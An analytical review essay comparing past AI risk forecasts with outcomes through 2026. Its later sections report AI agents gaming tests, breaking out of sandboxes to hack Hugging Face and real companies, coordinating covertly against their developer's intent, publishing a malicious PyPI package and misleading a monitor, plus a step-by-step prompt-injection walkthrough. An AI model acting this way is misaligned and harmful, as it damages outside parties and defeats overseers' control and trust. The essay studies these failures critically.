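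The report excluded models that combine language with images, harms that depend on a specific application, and risks that would need capabilities several years away. None of its 21 headings covers prompt injection or models that take actions with tools. It was therefore a better guide to the chatbots of 2023 than to the agents that followed.

Public discussion after ChatGPT's release added new worries to those in the guidelines. *ChatGPT in the public eye* (Cohen, Khavkin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 368,359 tweets from February to June 2023 and found five broad topics, two of them critical. In one, people discussed fairness and transparency, much as the guidelines had, and in the other they worried about what ChatGPT could generate. Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public.

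The same was true of academic writing. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 167 papers on large general-purpose models and sorted the harms into 14 categories. A substantial share of the papers dealt with bias and discrimination. Fewer dealt with people's overdependence on AI, though the reviewers warn that a theme's absence from their sample doesn't mean researchers consider it unimportant. Hagendorff's 2024 review of the ethics of generative AI lists 378 issues under 19 topics. Fairness was still the most discussed, but fabrication and the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend now each had a topic.

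Domínguez Hernández and colleagues call catastrophic risks speculative and argue that governments have focused too much on them and too little on harms that people already suffer. Their review documents the present harms well, but it cannot establish how much attention the catastrophic risks deserve, because the number of papers on a harm is weak evidence of its size or probability.

The broadest catalogue is *The AI Risk Repository*, a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere keep adding to. The March 2026 version (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. All but five of the documents appeared after 2020, so it mostly describes the later period.

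On average, a document covered only eight of the 24 subdomains. More than three-quarters of documents included a risk from the domain of AI safety, failures and limitations. That domain includes ordinary unreliability and decisions nobody can explain, as well as AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, so the figure does not measure concern about loss of control. Seven percent of documents covered risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 percent covered the welfare of AI systems.

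Comparing the guidelines with the 2021 report and the repository gives a rough picture of what changed:

| Theme | Guidelines up to 2019 | 2021 report and 2026 repository | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair treatment of groups | 68 of 84 documents | A main heading in both | Persists |
| Privacy | 47 of 84 documents | A main heading in both | Persists |
| Transparency | 73 of 84 documents | Not a heading in 2021; one of 24 subdomains in 2026 | Persists, less prominent |
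| Deliberate misuse | Political abuse in hardly any of 22 guidelines | A main heading in both | Grows |
| Too much trust in AI | A few documents | Part of a main heading in both | Grows |
| AI acting against human goals | A few documents, such as OpenAI's charter | Left out in 2021; a subdomain in 2026 | Grows |
| False statements by AI | No theme of its own | A main heading in both | New |
| Several AI systems interacting | No theme of its own | Not a heading in 2021; a subdomain in 2026 | New |

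"New" here means new as a separate theme in this kind of writing, since somebody had usually raised the possibility before. Transparency may also only appear to have declined, because it is largely a remedy and so ranks higher in a list of principles than in a list of harms.

The continuity between 2021 and 2026 also comes partly from method. Slattery and colleagues adapted their seven domains from a 2022 version of the scheme by Weidinger and colleagues, so the two sets of headings would look alike even if the underlying worries had shifted somewhat. The domain they had to add, on AI safety, failures and limitations, is a more informative difference, because the earlier scheme had no suitable place for those risks.

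### Whether "do no harm" was enough

A defender of the early guidelines could object that they left nothing out, because 60 of the 84 documents in the largest count mentioned avoiding harm, and that covers invented court cases, manipulated voters and anything else that might go wrong.

Broad principles stay valid when the technology changes, and an employee or a regulator can appeal to them when an unforeseen harm occurs. But they don't count as predictions, because no event could prove them wrong. As guidance, they help only readers who already know where the harm will come from.

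There is also some evidence that general principles have little effect on decisions. Hagendorff describes an experiment in which McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical decisions from their field. There was no statistically significant difference in answers between participants who saw the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and those who did not. Hagendorff concludes that the effectiveness of such codes is "almost zero", which is too strong, because showing people a code during a survey is a weak intervention and 168 participants may be too few to reveal a small effect. Still, the result gives companies no reason to expect that publishing principles will change what their engineers do.

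Steven Schwartz wrote a legal brief that cited court cases invented by ChatGPT. If OpenAI and his law firm had tried to follow the principles of 2019, transparency would have required OpenAI to tell users about the system's limitations. OpenAI did warn them that ChatGPT could give incorrect information, and Schwartz relied on it anyway. Responsibility would have required a person to answer for the brief, but lawyers already answer for what they file in court.

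The EU expert group came closest to anticipating fabrication. It advised that a system that cannot avoid occasional errors should be able to indicate how likely they are. A scoring model can do this by attaching a probability to its result, but ChatGPT presented the invented cases as confidently as real ones, and OpenAI had no reliable way to make it do otherwise. The group had foreseen inaccurate predictions but not fluent false text, so fabrication counts as *named but arrived by another route* for the group and *barely named* for most other guidelines.

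A much narrower rule, requiring lawyers to look up every case in a legal database before citing it, would have prevented the filing. One can derive that rule from "do no harm" only after learning that language models invent sources. Weidinger and colleagues had explained in 2021 why such models would give false information and named law as a field where it could do damage. A law firm that read their report would have had good reason to check the citations, but few firms were likely to come across it.

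## Predictions with dates, checked against the outcome

A prediction with a deadline can turn out wrong, unlike a principle such as "do no harm". Three sets of dated predictions cover AI in these years. The research company Gartner issued a list every autumn, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published his own on 1 January 2018, and in 2016 a team of researchers surveyed specialists in machine learning. Even with dates, some of these predictions are hard to check. Many of Gartner's give a year and a percentage but nothing anybody could count, and whether several of Brooks's came true depends on how "driverless" is defined.

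### Gartner's annual lists

Gartner sells research and advice to the people who run companies' computer systems. Each October it announces ten "strategic predictions" at a conference. The 2015 list dealt mostly with machines that act on their own. Gartner (2015) predicted that by 2018 "robo-bosses" would supervise more than 3 million workers, and that machines would write a fifth of business content, such as shareholder reports and press releases. The 2016 list contained almost nothing about AI risk. Gartner (2016) expected algorithms to improve the behaviour of more than a billion workers by 2020, and acknowledged only that some people might find this creepy.

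Gartner (2017) made predictions about false information and jobs. In a February 2018 press release, the company made its best-known AI prediction, that 85 percent of AI projects would give erroneous outcomes because of bias (Gartner, 2018). That October, it added two hopeful predictions about missing people and hospital visits (Gartner, 2018).

| Gartner's claim | Deadline | Outcome | Could anyone check it? |
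|---|---|---|---|
| "Robo-bosses" supervise more than 3 million workers | 2018 | Probably right | Only with a generous definition |
| Machines write 20 percent of business content | 2018 | Too early | Roughly |
| AI makes fake content faster than AI can detect it | 2020 | Already true in 2017, according to Gartner | It could hardly fail |
| AI creates 2.3 million jobs and eliminates 1.8 million | 2020 | Unknown | No |
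| People in mature economies consume more false information than true | 2022 | Unknown | No |
| 85 percent of AI projects give erroneous outcomes because of bias | Through 2022 | Unknown | No |
| Face recognition cuts the number of missing people by 80 percent | 2023 | Wrong | Yes |
| AI-enhanced virtual care cuts US emergency visits by 20 million | 2023 | Unknown | Only in part |

People often quote Gartner's prediction that 85 percent of AI projects would give wrong results as a claim that 85 percent would fail, but a project can give some wrong answers and still be worth the money. Neither version can be checked, because nobody has a list of all AI projects. Gartner also didn't say how many errors a project needed to count. If one biased result is enough, 85 percent may be too low, since nearly every model makes mistakes and Gartner included bias in "the teams responsible for managing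 them". If most of a project's results had to be wrong, 85 percent seems far too high. In the same press release, Gartner reported that only 4 percent of chief information officers had put AI into use, so there were few finished projects from which to estimate a rate.

To check the prediction about false information, someone would have to record what people read, watch and hear, and then judge every item. Gartner made this harder by extending the claim beyond news to any digital content that is not factual or authentic, which could include advertisements and films. The prediction about fake content has the opposite fault. Daryl Plummer, the analyst who presented the list, remarked in the same announcement that detection already lagged behind creation, so Gartner was predicting for 2020 what it believed to be true in 2017. (How much harm fake content did is a separate question.)

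No statistical office counts the jobs that AI created or eliminated. In 2020 the pandemic destroyed far more jobs than Gartner had predicted AI would either create or eliminate, which would have hidden any AI effect of that size. Hospitals do count emergency visits, but measuring a reduction "due to" virtual care would require knowing how many visits there would have been without it.

The prediction about missing people was the easiest to check, and it was wrong. American police still record hundreds of thousands of missing people each year. The "robo-boss" prediction was more accurate. Gartner meant software that judges workers by their output and customer ratings. Ride-hailing apps manage drivers in roughly this way, and they had millions of drivers by 2018. Gartner was also right that machines would write business documents, but this became common only with large language models, several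 years after the deadline.

When Tech Monitor, a trade publication, looked into analysts' predictions, Gartner defended its reliability by pointing to its "rigorous" peer review and calling itself "a trusted provider of expertise and insights", but it did not offer a success rate. Peer review happens before publication, so it cannot show how often predictions come true. Early in 2009, for example, Gartner projected the sharpest fall in PC sales in history, and later that year it reported the strongest growth in seven years. Its competitor Forrester told Tech Monitor that it goes back over its predictions every year. Greg Morley, who runs IT at the British company United Living, wanted an independent review of what all the big analyst firms had got right and wrong.

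Gartner still publishes these lists. One of the three categories in Gartner's (2025) predictions was "insidious AI". An executive may find such a list useful for prompting discussion, but the percentages make the predictions look like measurements, and the 2015–2018 lists did not justify that impression.

### Brooks and "no earlier than"

Brooks led a robotics research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and has founded several robot companies, one of which has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018) starts from the observation that people underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first demonstration. Most of its predictions give a year before which an event will not happen ("no earlier than"). Some also have a "by" date, and a few events are placed after 2050. Brooks promised to review the list every January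 until 2050.

A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. If it happens decades later or never, the prediction still counts as correct, which helped Brooks whenever a technology developed slowly. But his dates were informative, because many people in 2018 expected earlier ones. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) charts twenty predictions by executives about self-driving cars. Eighteen were due by the time he wrote, and by his count none had come true.

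| Brooks's claim | Date | Outcome by mid-2026 | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 | Yes, and almost certainly right |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere | Not before 2032 | San Francisco has had something very similar since at least January 2025 | Only after deciding whether remote human help is allowed |
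| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context and doesn't repeat itself | Laboratory version not before 2023, in use in 2025 | "Too optimistic", according to Brooks | Only after defining long-term context |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models, in 2023 | Only after defining "beyond" |
| A robot that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one kind | Yes, and almost certainly right |

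The two taxi predictions show how much freedom a forecaster has when marking his own work. In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that Waymo had a San Francisco service that "looks and feels like" the one he had ruled out before 2032. He did not mark himself wrong. He had created a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened but not as their promoters had promised. Remote staff help Waymo's cars when they get stuck, so Brooks doesn't consider them driverless.

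During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for human confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

However, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, relaxed the definition for the prediction about 50 cities to allow services with remote operators. He is still confident of being right, because Waymo would have to go from ten cities to fifty in a single year. The same definition would make the 2032 prediction wrong by about seven years. The relaxed definition is more useful for a city deciding when to plan for robotaxis, because the cars can block a street with or without remote help.

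Brooks judged his prediction about conversational agents more strictly. He wrote "I was too optimistic" because a language model has no lasting memory beyond the text it is processing. By then some chatbots could save notes about a user and consult them in later conversations, so a more generous judge might have counted the prediction as correct.

The "next big thing" is Brooks's most impressive prediction and the hardest to judge. Deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, was behind most of the AI advances of the 2010s. Brooks expected something beyond it to win general acceptance between 2023 and 2027, and to come from research that had already been published. Large language models fit the dates, and the key paper on their design had appeared in June 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be language models. At the start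 of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

Read strictly, Brooks's prediction of something beyond deep learning has not come true yet, because language models are themselves a form of deep learning, as he explains in his own scorecard. A later version of the prediction, quoted on the blog New Savanna (2022), said that the next big thing would replace deep learning "as the go to hot topic", and language models did that. Journalists have tended to accept this more generous reading. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) praised Brooks for "fighting the hype, one successful prediction at a time". Brooks had also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories about the end of the deep learning era.

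Even if we read the prediction generously, its date was little help to anyone listing risks. A law firm that knew in 2018 that a major development in AI would arrive in 2023 would have had no reason to worry about AI inventing court cases.

Brooks leaves his original wording and dates in place, so readers can disagree with his marks. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, tried to limit his own discretion in scoring his 2017 forecasts by asking outside experts to help and explaining his decisions. He still found that he had forgotten to specify how to score some forecasts about Atari games. The IEEE Computer Society (2019) gave its own technology predictions for that year a B.

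### What machine learning researchers expected in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked when 32 specific tasks would become feasible for AI, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. Each respondent saw only some of the tasks, so as few as 24 people answered some questions.

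Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the answers six and a half years later. In the table below, the dates for essays, bestsellers and trucks are the overall estimates by Grace and colleagues. The other dates are medians that Levermore took from one version of the question.

| Task for AI | Year with an even chance | Outcome | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
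| Fold laundry as well as people | End of 2021 | Not by February 2023 | Yes |
| Write a high-school essay that earns high marks | 2026 | About 2023 | Yes |
| Write good code in the programming language Python | 2026 | By February 2023 | Yes, roughly |
| Drive a truck | 2027 | Not yet due | Yes |
| Write a bestselling book | 2049 | Not yet due | A book could be feasible before anyone publishes it |
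| Win the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students | 2051 | By 2026 | Yes |
| Prove and generate top theorems | 2066 | 2026, at least for the proofs | Mostly |

The largest errors were in mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems, with proofs that a computer can check line by line, about forty years before the survey's median date. People had posed those problems, whereas the survey's task included coming up with the theorems, but an error of decades is hard to explain by that difference alone. Systems that can prove such results are also well beyond the level of the Putnam, which respondents had expected AI to win in 2051.

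The error on school essays was much smaller, and its size depends on how the survey asked the question. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year by which AI would have a 50 percent chance of managing the task, the median answer was 2023. They asked other respondents how likely this was within a fixed number of years, and the average of the two methods was 2026. Levermore thought AI could not quite do the task in February 2023, but chatbots could soon afterwards. The 2023 forecast was therefore about right, and the 2026 average was three years too late.

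Levermore judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had become feasible by February 2023, while the researchers' answers implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy that averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the result (1 if the task became feasible, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

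The researchers scored 0.21. If they had expected every task to take 50% longer, their score would have worsened to about 0.27. When Levermore shuffled their dates at random among the tasks, it worsened to 0.31, which he took as some evidence that they knew which areas would progress fastest.

The result looks weaker against a simple benchmark, because giving all 32 tasks the same 31 percent chance would also have scored about 0.21. Nobody in 2016 could have known that 31 percent was the right figure, and Levermore's rounding probably made the researchers' score slightly worse. But they seem to have judged the overall pace of progress better than the order in which tasks would be achieved. Levermore found that writing and coding had advanced faster than they expected, while game playing and robotics had advanced more slowly.

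The survey also covered outcomes that can't be checked by a set date. Respondents gave a median probability of 5 percent to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that surpasses people at every task. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and 12 percent wanted less. Ethics guidelines over the next few years rarely mentioned loss of control, though evidently not all machine learning researchers considered it absurd.

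### How wrong dates distort a list of risks

Organisations usually rank risks by likelihood and damage over a planning period of perhaps five or ten years. If a capability seems fifty years away, its risks will almost never make the list, however serious they are. Somebody who relied on the dates from the 2016 survey would have prepared for laundry robots and displaced truck drivers and ignored automated mathematics. Respondents put the automation of truck driving 10 to 13 years away, depending on where they had studied, while the medians for the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years. Risks from AI that speeds up AI research would therefore have looked like a problem for the next century, although a system can speed up research long before it can do a researcher's whole job.

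Business advice had the same weakness. In the press release with the 85 percent figure, the Gartner analyst Whit Andrews told executives to "leave behind notions of vast teams of infinitely duplicable 'smart agents'". That was sensible in 2018, when software could not do such work, but an executive who took the advice as lasting had no reason to think about what an agent might do without permission. Brooks avoided this mistake with driverless cars and home robots because he knew how hard the physical tasks were, but his caution did not help him as much with predictions about language.

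More accurate dates would have helped only partly, because the survey asked when AI would do a task well, and many harms come from AI that does a task badly but convincingly. By February 2023 Levermore counted "answers factoids better than experts" among the tasks that AI had mastered. Even a perfect forecast of that milestone would not have predicted fabrication, because a system can beat experts on average and still make things up.

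### Job losses, expected and reported

Forecasts of job losses were tested more recently, over one year and with similar survey questions at the start and end. In June and July 2025, 32 percent of McKinsey's respondents at organisations using AI expected it to shrink their workforce over the following year. In May and June 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 14 percent reported such a decline, while two-thirds reported little or no change.

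The 552 people who took part in both years showed the same pattern, so a change in who answered probably does not explain the gap. The surveys were slightly less than a year apart, so a few planned cuts may have come too late to count, but hardly enough to explain a difference of more than half.

Respondents also overestimated job growth. In 2025, 13 percent expected AI to increase their workforce, and a year later 8 percent reported that it had. Respondents had expected AI to both cut and add staff faster than it did. Many organisations had only recently begun to use AI at scale, and reorganising work around even a good new tool takes time.

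These figures count organisations rather than jobs, so apart from an adjustment for each country's share of the world economy, a small cut at a small company counts as much as a large cut at a large one. They also depend on managers' opinions about whether AI caused a decline. This is a milder form of the problem with Gartner's 1.8 million, because a manager at least knows whether the workforce shrank. For the companies in these surveys, job displacement belongs under *named but smaller or later than expected*.

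That conclusion could change soon. In 2026, 39 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next year, a larger share than in 2025. If they are wrong by the same proportion as before, about 17 percent will report a reduction in 2027. But one year's error is weak evidence for adjusting the forecast this way, especially now that large companies are using more agents, so a company planning its hiring should allow for a much higher figure.

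## Design faults that engineers listed, and later tests

Some engineers described faults that could lead a machine learning system to cause unintended harm. They suggested experiments for studying each fault but did not predict when it would appear. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed five faults and illustrated them with an imaginary cleaning robot. All five have since appeared in some form in agents built on large language models. In 2026, several of these agents broke into the computers of real companies during security tests.

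### Five faults in a cleaning robot

The six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, meaning cases in which a designer had a task in mind but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They wanted problems that researchers could study on existing systems, whereas much of the public debate had been about superintelligent machines.

Several of the faults start with the objective function, the formula for the score that a system learns to maximise. Suppose a robot earns points for moving a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because doing so doesn't lower its score. Amodei and colleagues called this a negative side effect. A designer can subtract points for broken vases, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage.

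They therefore considered a general penalty, *d(s, s₀)*, for the distance between the room's current state, *s*, and its starting state, *s₀*. A robot with this penalty would resist every change to the room, including those made by people. A better penalty would compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is holding a heavy box.

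The second fault is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. A cleaning robot that earns points when it sees no mess can turn off its camera. If its designer notices that clean offices use more bleach, and so rewards the robot for using bleach, it can pour bleach down the drain.

Oversight is difficult because thorough checks take a long time. A person who spent hours inspecting the office could judge the robot's work well, but nobody can do that after every training attempt. Designers therefore use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to pass it by hiding the dirt.

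Unsafe exploration is a danger for any system that learns by trial and error. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The last fault appears when conditions differ from those in training, as when a robot that learned to clean offices starts work in a factory.

Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to matter more as systems learned more by trial and error, worked in more complicated surroundings and acted with less human approval. They thought software that only made recommendations could do relatively little harm. Chatbots later did a good deal of damage just by giving people false answers, but the paper was right about the direction AI was taking.

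### Cheating in games and coding tasks

The best-known example of reward hacking comes from a boat-racing game. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the game and rewarded it for scoring points, which boats earn by hitting targets along the course. The program stopped racing and went round in circles, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. OpenAI used the example again in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) to explain a much more serious case of cheating.

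Developers now train language models by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark. Coding suits this because a program either passes its tests or fails them. But a model can learn to pass the tests without writing the program they were meant to check.

In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software package. The agent found a previously unknown flaw in the testing system, used it to access the original package, and copied that into its answer to get a high score. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to one of its internal research models and found that elaborate cheating of this kind, which the training rewarded, had become more common during the run.

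Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, used an AI classifier to search its training records for a milder fault, in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. For Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models in 2026, the classifier flagged between 1.7 and 3.4 percent of training episodes, depending on the stage of training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in 42 percent of the flagged episodes, the model had reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. These percentages are approximate because the classifier probably made mistakes.

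An experiment in the same assessment suggests that cheating on tests can lead to worse behavior. Researchers trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking. They then gave this variant and eight ordinary Claude models a simulated security exercise in which the only way to get the answer was to break into an imitation of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The variant attacked the site in 38 percent of its runs, and the ordinary models never did. One of those eight was Opus 4.8, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. But the researchers deliberately made the break-in easy and set out to produce a model that cheats, so the 38 percent does not indicate how often ordinary training would have this result.

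OpenAI's models had broken into the real Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test in which agents must exploit software weaknesses to retrieve a hidden answer. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but the agents rarely gave up. They used previously unknown security flaws to get out of their closed environment and look for solutions elsewhere. At Hugging Face they ran their own code on 41 servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

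The agents also worked together, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They used a shared software store as a message board, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed there came from the 198 that no model had solved. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They continued because they had read that the test also checked how an agent had found the answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

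OpenAI considers the search for ready-made solutions a main cause of the break-in, so the break-in is the clearest case of reward hacking doing harm outside a laboratory. The events leading up to it also show unsafe exploration. During training in May and June, agents found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. By 4 July, agents had used the software store so heavily that it went out of service. Amodei and colleagues had worried about what a robot might break while learning, and in this case OpenAI's own network was among the things at risk.

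### From altered stop signs to prompt injection

*Concrete Problems* only briefly mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered so that a neural network misclassifies them. An image classifier uses an image's pixels to compute a score for each possible label. An attacker can calculate which small changes will raise a wrong label's score above the right one's. By 2017 researchers had shown that a few stickers on a stop sign could make a classifier label it as a speed limit sign, although any driver would still have recognized it as a stop sign.

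For language models, the nearest equivalent is prompt injection. A typical attack goes like this:

1. An outsider puts a sentence on a web page that tells AI assistants to find the user's saved details and send them to a certain address.
2. A user who knows nothing about this asks an assistant to summarise the page.
3. The assistant's software passes the request and the page to the model as text.
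4. The model has no reliable way to tell the user's instructions from the outsider's, and may follow both.
5. If the assistant can read the saved details and send data, it carries out the theft itself.

In 2025 researchers at the security company Tenable found three weaknesses of this general kind in Google's Gemini. One was in an assistant that helps customers manage their Google cloud services. Attackers could have planted instructions in the activity logs it read. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* reports that the attacks could work with little or no need to trick the user. The information at risk included users' locations, according to OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025). Google fixed the flaws after Tenable reported them. The findings are evidence that such thefts were possible, but not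 that criminals committed them.

Both attacks use material that a system takes in from its surroundings, but they cause different mistakes. The classifier misreads the sign, while a language model can read a web page correctly and still follow the attacker's instructions in it, so more accurate reading does not prevent prompt injection. Prompt injection also takes less skill, since a plain sentence may be enough. It can do more damage because an agent can misuse any tool it has, while a classifier can only give the wrong label. Prompt injection is best classed as *named but arrived by another route*.

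Something similar happened among OpenAI's agents in July, without an outside attacker. One agent paused after writing in its reasoning that it should not harm real systems. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

### Security tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic described its first findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth incident that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others of similar severity.

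All four incidents happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The instructions also did not specify which computers were part of the exercise. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as developers usually do when measuring what a model can do.

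In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. It needed an email address to register, and at one point looked for money to buy a phone number. Early on it had written that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all of them probably scanners that security companies use to check new software. One of these systems leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company that ran it. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

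Claude Opus 4.7 failed to solve its exercise and then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It attacked the real company in four runs. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, the model described the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

An internal research model lost its target when the computer shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched for the target, concluded after long deliberation that the internet was a sealed copy, and broke into another company's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic reran the model from that point many times, and it stopped within ten further actions in only 5.5 percent of the reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

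The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its own target unreachable in January 2026. It tried to end the exercise, but another configuration error had disabled the command for doing so. It tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it got into an outsider's computer, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

Meta and Google had similar cases, also in tests run by Irregular. Meta said in August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw in another company's service after a configuration error gave the model internet access. Irregular called this the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The fictional target again shared its name with a real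 company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Gemini stopped when it recognised that the companies were real.

### Human errors and model faults

People made many of the mistakes in these cases. They left the connection open, gave fictional companies the names of real ones and didn't tell the models which computers were off limits. Nobody was watching closely enough to intervene, although the Claude runs took about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, was surprised that the developers had not monitored their models in real time, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

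The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents stemmed from a problem with the supply of tests, not four independent failures by models. In July Anthropic took a similar view, calling them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making models act as people intend). By September it had changed its mind and attributed them partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

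The evidence for this change comes mainly from experiments in which Anthropic's researchers edited the records and reran the models from chosen points. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company's website in about 69 percent of reruns. Evidence that the business was real made almost no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the figure to 23 percent, nearly all of it harmless reading. An explicit instruction from the operator reduced it to zero, so one sentence in the original instructions might have prevented the attack. Much as in the case of the vase, the people who set the task had left out a constraint that seemed obvious to them.

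Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. In reruns, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before. Only a statement that left no room for doubt stopped it from publishing the package as planned. Reminding it of the limits of the exercise made it stop 90 percent of the time when the reminder had just been given, but only 40 percent when the model had taken three more steps since.

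The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during its own tests, and the model again took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Closing the connection left open by mistake in the Irregular tests would have prevented the four incidents there, as Anthropic believes, but it would not have corrected the model's behaviour.

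These incidents fit three of the 2016 problems well. The harm to outside companies was a side effect of pursuing the flag. Conditions had also changed since training, because developers train models largely in simulations and these exercises led to the real internet. Anthropic suspects that its models may assume they are in a simulation when unsure. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had warned in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. Mythos 5 instead mistook real use for a test.

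The third problem is oversight that does not keep up with the amount of work. No person could read 481 million records, so Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Anthropic also tested its existing monitors on the old incidents. Several would have caught them, but one would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning misled the monitor.

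Anthropic also built simulated tests to see whether other models would behave in the same way. One was a security exercise with no permitted solution. The other set ordinary software and data tasks that a model could not finish without going beyond its test environment. The models appear roughly from oldest to newest:

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action, security exercise (%) | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment, coding tasks (%) |
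|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but in the security exercise both did worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The improvement in the coding tasks is more convincing. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour in these simulations, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary work. The newer models took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was fake.

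Anthropic was investigating its own products, but the September account is more damaging to the company than the July one, which is some reason to trust it. The evaluation group METR has begun an independent inquiry.

### How well the 2016 list held up

Reward hacking and inadequate oversight are classed as *named and occurred*. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) explained how each would arise, using a cleaning robot as its example, and the explanations also apply to coding agents. Unsafe exploration is in the same class, but on less evidence, which comes mainly from OpenAI's training runs. The paper's examples are more dated than the faults they illustrate, because they involve robots and programs that played video games. It did not discuss a text predictor that could use a computer.

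Side effects and changed conditions are closer to *named but arrived by another route*. The cleaning robot breaks the vase because its score doesn't account for vases. Mythos 5 had the relevant information, since it could write that the attack would be wrong if the internet was real. Researchers showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said the systems were real in about 1 percent of its actions. The 2016 paper offers little guidance on a system that can recognise a rule and the facts that make it apply, and then find reasons to disregard both.

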